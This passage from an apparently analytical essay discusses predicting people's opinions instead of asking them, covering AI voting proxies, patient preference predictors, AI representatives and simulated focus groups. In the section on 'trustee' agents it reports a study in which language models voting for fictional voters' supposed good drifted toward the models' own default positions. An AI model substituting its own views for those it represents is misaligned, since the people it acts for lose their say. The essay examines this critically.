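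Low and colleagues found two further gaps. When a user does edit an opinion, the platform has no way to distinguish an agent's mistake from a change in the user's opinion. Correcting the user's profile also affects only what the agent writes later. If the same mistake appears in twenty earlier discussions, the user has to find and fix each one, so users with more active agents have more to correct.

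### People who differ from their group

If 80 percent of retired farmers in a region oppose lowering the voting age, marking them all as opposed wrongs the other 20 percent. Averaging each farmer's predicted probability of opposing it avoids this without assigning a view to anyone.

Even if a model correctly predicts that a retired farmer favors a change, she can object that the prediction doesn't depend on what she thinks. If she changed her mind, her vote would change, but an estimate based on her age, job and region would not. A model that used her own statements would partly restore the connection between her opinion and the estimate. A random survey probably wouldn't ask for her opinion either, but it would give her the same chance as everyone else to state it.

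### The alternative to a prediction

Often the alternative to predicting people's opinions is not consulting them at all, whereas these objections compare prediction with asking. Voting on all 275 statements in the Anthropic consultation would take about 46 minutes at ten seconds each, and a government makes far more decisions than that in a year. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) argues for AI proxies on the grounds that representative democracy exists because not everyone can be present for every decision.

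Without predicted votes, people who cannot take part may have no influence on the result. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) studied groups that vote repeatedly under rules designed to give minorities their share of wins over time. When voters missed rounds, influence became less equal and some people went longer without getting their way. The researchers trained a delegate for each absent voter on that voter's preferences and let it cast that person's vote. Fairness usually returned to a level not significantly different from full turnout. This is a good argument for using a predicted vote when a person would otherwise have none, but not for replacing the votes of people who turned up.

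Elected representatives also act on guesses about what voters want. Lazar and Manuali accept that politicians often represent people badly and that an AI agent could follow a person's preferences more closely. But voters choose their politicians and can remove those who guess wrong. Revel and Pénigaud add that politicians have to answer for their decisions, while a language model can plausibly justify any output and bears no responsibility for it.

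### Patients who cannot speak

The argument for substitution is strongest when the person cannot answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped and who has been in a vegetative state for months. She left no instructions. Her husband and her parents disagree about whether she would want doctors to continue tube feeding.

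In many countries, when a patient cannot make a decision, the relatives should try to decide as the patient would have, a standard known as substituted judgment. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) divides this standard into the factual question of what the patient would choose if she could and the moral claim that the right decision is the one that matches that choice. These correspond closely to the two premises about consultation, except that here there is no vote to cancel. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), a quarter to a third of hospitalized adults cannot make their own decisions when important ones arise.

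Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. Researchers test them by describing hypothetical illnesses to patients who can still answer, then asking a relative to guess the answers. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007) describes a review of 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who decide on their behalf. In a later collection of studies, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, the median rate of agreement was 71 percent. The rate varies greatly with the scenario, and in Matheis-Kraft's 1997 study of 60 pairs it ranged from 17 to 97 percent. Surrogates in that study did better after listening to the patient discuss their values. All these figures measure agreement with hypothetical choices, because nobody can learn what a patient wants once the patient is unable to say.

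The bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler, with colleagues, proposed a patient preference predictor. They would survey a large random sample of the public about treatment in various situations, relate the answers to traits such as age and gender, and use the pattern to predict what a particular patient would want. Pollsters use nearly the same method to estimate the opinions of people they have not reached. Earp and colleagues think the predictor could well be more accurate than most relatives.

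A predictor could be more accurate than surrogates without knowing much about the patient. If 75 percent of people would refuse a ventilator in a permanent coma, a program that always predicted refusal would be right 75 percent of the time, which is above the surrogates' median accuracy. In the tests of digital twins, using demographic traits was only slightly more accurate than always predicting the most common answer. The predictor might beat relatives on average and still fail patients with unusual wishes, whom a relative is best placed to recognize.

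### The autonomy objection

According to Earp and colleagues, critics of the predictor say that even an accurate prediction would fail to respect the patient's autonomy, because it uses the wrong kind of evidence. The woman in the example may have had religious or personal reasons for her wishes, but the wishes of other 26-year-old women were not among those reasons. On the strictest version of this view, a decision on her behalf should use only reasons and evidence that she herself would have considered.

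One answer is that relatives also rely on generalizations, such as what people of the patient's faith usually want, and that poor guesses do little for her autonomy. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, go further by proposing different evidence. Their personalized version would further train a language model on the patient's own emails, health records, earlier treatment decisions, and answers to questionnaires she completed while well. It would also predict how certain she would be and how she would want the decision made, including how much say her family should have. As far as they knew at the time, nobody had built or tested such a system.

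Using her own words addresses the complaint about other people's data, but the model might still not reach its answer through her reasons. It could instead rely on a pattern in her emails that happens to correlate with refusing treatment. Its accuracy is also uncertain. Judging by the tests of digital twins, a questionnaire about treatment would probably predict her choice better than years of email on other subjects.

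The patient's permission would help more than either. If she agreed in advance to the use of a predictor, using it would carry out her own decision about how the choice should be made, and the type of data would matter much less. Earp and colleagues would prefer to have the patient's permission but would otherwise accept a surrogate's, which is weaker support for the claim that using the predictor respects her autonomy.

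Families seem open to using a predictor of a patient's preferences as long as they control how decisions are made. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for patients, 21 of whom supported using a predictor. The other five would not use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests, not the patient's likely choice. A major theme of the interviews was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made. Some people worried that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care.

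### When people could have answered

The argument for predicting an unconscious patient's wishes does not apply to people a project could have asked. When a patient is unconscious, the alternative is a relative's guess, so a predictor that is right 80 percent of the time could be an improvement. A conscious patient can answer for herself. If a surgeon operated on her without asking because a model predicted with 99 percent confidence that she would agree, the surgeon would have done something seriously wrong, even if she would have agreed. Similarly, if a delirious patient is likely to recover soon and the treatment can wait, the doctors should wait and ask her.

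Most people whose views an AI developer wants can be asked, like the conscious patient. The developer saves money by not asking them, and it can usually postpone a rule about chatbot behavior for a few weeks, so it needs a better justification than the hospital does. Cost can be a justification because the developer can't ask everyone, but it can still ask a few hundred people chosen at random. The comparison with the hospital is closer for people whom no survey can reach, such as those with advanced dementia.

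In one respect, prediction is easier to justify for the public than for the patient. If the model is wrong about her, she gets treatment she would have refused. Mistakes about individual members of the public can cancel out in a total, although the tests of filled-in votes showed that they often don't.

### AI representatives

Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, define a good AI representative by its effect on the group's decision. The agent has to lead, on average, to outcomes worth the same to the participants as if the person had taken part, but it need not copy what the person would have said. This is sensible up to a point, because two differently worded comments can have the same effect.

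They tested the idea with data from the Habermas Machine, whose participants also criticize a draft of the group statement before the system revises it. The agents wrote only these criticisms. One participant thought a wealth tax might drive rich people out of the country. The larger trained agent made the same point, while the smaller one approved the draft. When the larger agents replaced every participant's criticism, the revised statements scored about as well as before, according to a model that predicts how much people would agree. No participant judged the agents or the new statements.

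When agents replaced only one person, even the untrained ones made little difference to how another model judged the results. Jarrett and colleagues suggest that the Habermas Machine tends to ignore unusual criticisms. This exposes a weakness in judging agents by outcomes, because any agent would score perfectly if the process ignored the person it represents. In a referendum that passes by 53 to 47, an agent that votes against the wishes of the person it represents leaves the result unchanged, but that person would still object. Jarrett and colleagues intend their agents for simulations that help improve decision procedures, and say they do not advocate them as substitutes for human accountability.

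An agent could also try to do what is good for a person instead of what the person would choose. Political theorists call a representative who follows voters' wishes a delegate and one who uses independent judgment a trustee. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, compared the two using 100 fictional American voters and four language models. As delegates, the models predicted each voter's choice. As trustees, they estimated how good a yes or no vote would be for the voter, in one version with a score from 0 to 100 for each of six five-year periods. The total for each option was:

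U = Σ αᵗuₜ

Here uₜ is the score for period t, counting from 0, and α sets how much later periods count. Suppose "yes" scores 40 in the first period and 60 in each of the five later ones, while "no" scores 60 in the first and 40 in each later one. If α is 1, "yes" wins by 340 to 260. If α is 0.3, "no" wins by about 77 to 66. The researcher's choice of α therefore determines the vote, even though the voter's scores are the same in both cases.

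When the trustees gave the long term a high weight, their votes moved toward expert opinion on subjects such as vaccination and climate change. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to nearly 100. On contested questions, the votes moved toward GPT-4o's default positions, the ones it took when it had no voter to represent. Support for more immigration rose from 59 to 92 percent, and agreement with the default positions rose from 63 to 83 percent.

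Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed votes and bias. But the models' default positions matched expert opinion on every consensus topic, so the experiment can't show whether the trustees were weighing evidence or reverting to their defaults in both cases. Because the voters were fictional, it also can't show that anyone would have been better off. A trustee's vote is not a prediction of the person's answer, so comparing the two would not settle whether the vote was right. Someone might reasonably want such an agent, but that would be for the person to decide.

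### Simulated focus groups

Political parties use focus groups, which are small guided discussions among voters, and can now simulate them with language models. In *Fake Plastic Voters*, Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues (2026) propose rules for when such simulations are acceptable. They first consider the purpose of the focus group, then how much harm a wrong result could do and how closely the simulation is tied to data about real people.

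| Purpose | Stakes | Acceptable use of simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Testing messages | Internal brainstorming | Invented characters can suggest ideas and rough shortlists |
| Testing messages | Limited, reversible decisions | Characters built from real data, preferably with a quick check against people |
| Testing messages | Advertising, voter targeting | A check against people is compulsory, and only real groups or experiments can justify going ahead |
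| Learning how voters form and negotiate views | Any | Help with preparation and analysis for a group of real people |

The last row is strict because simulated participants tend to agree too readily, drift from their assigned characters and leave out minority views. Better models might overcome these empirical failings. Novelli and colleagues argue for the framework but did not test whether parties that follow it make better decisions.

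Some of their worries would remain even if simulations improved. A party faction could rerun a cheap simulation until it got the result it wanted. Staff who stop talking to voters may also lose the ability to interpret what voters say, and a party can't rebuild that skill in the middle of a campaign. In *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that simulated opinion could start to shape real opinion, because politicians help set what people think about and may repeat to voters what they learned from AI about public opinion. A later survey might then agree with the model partly because the model had influenced the people who answered.
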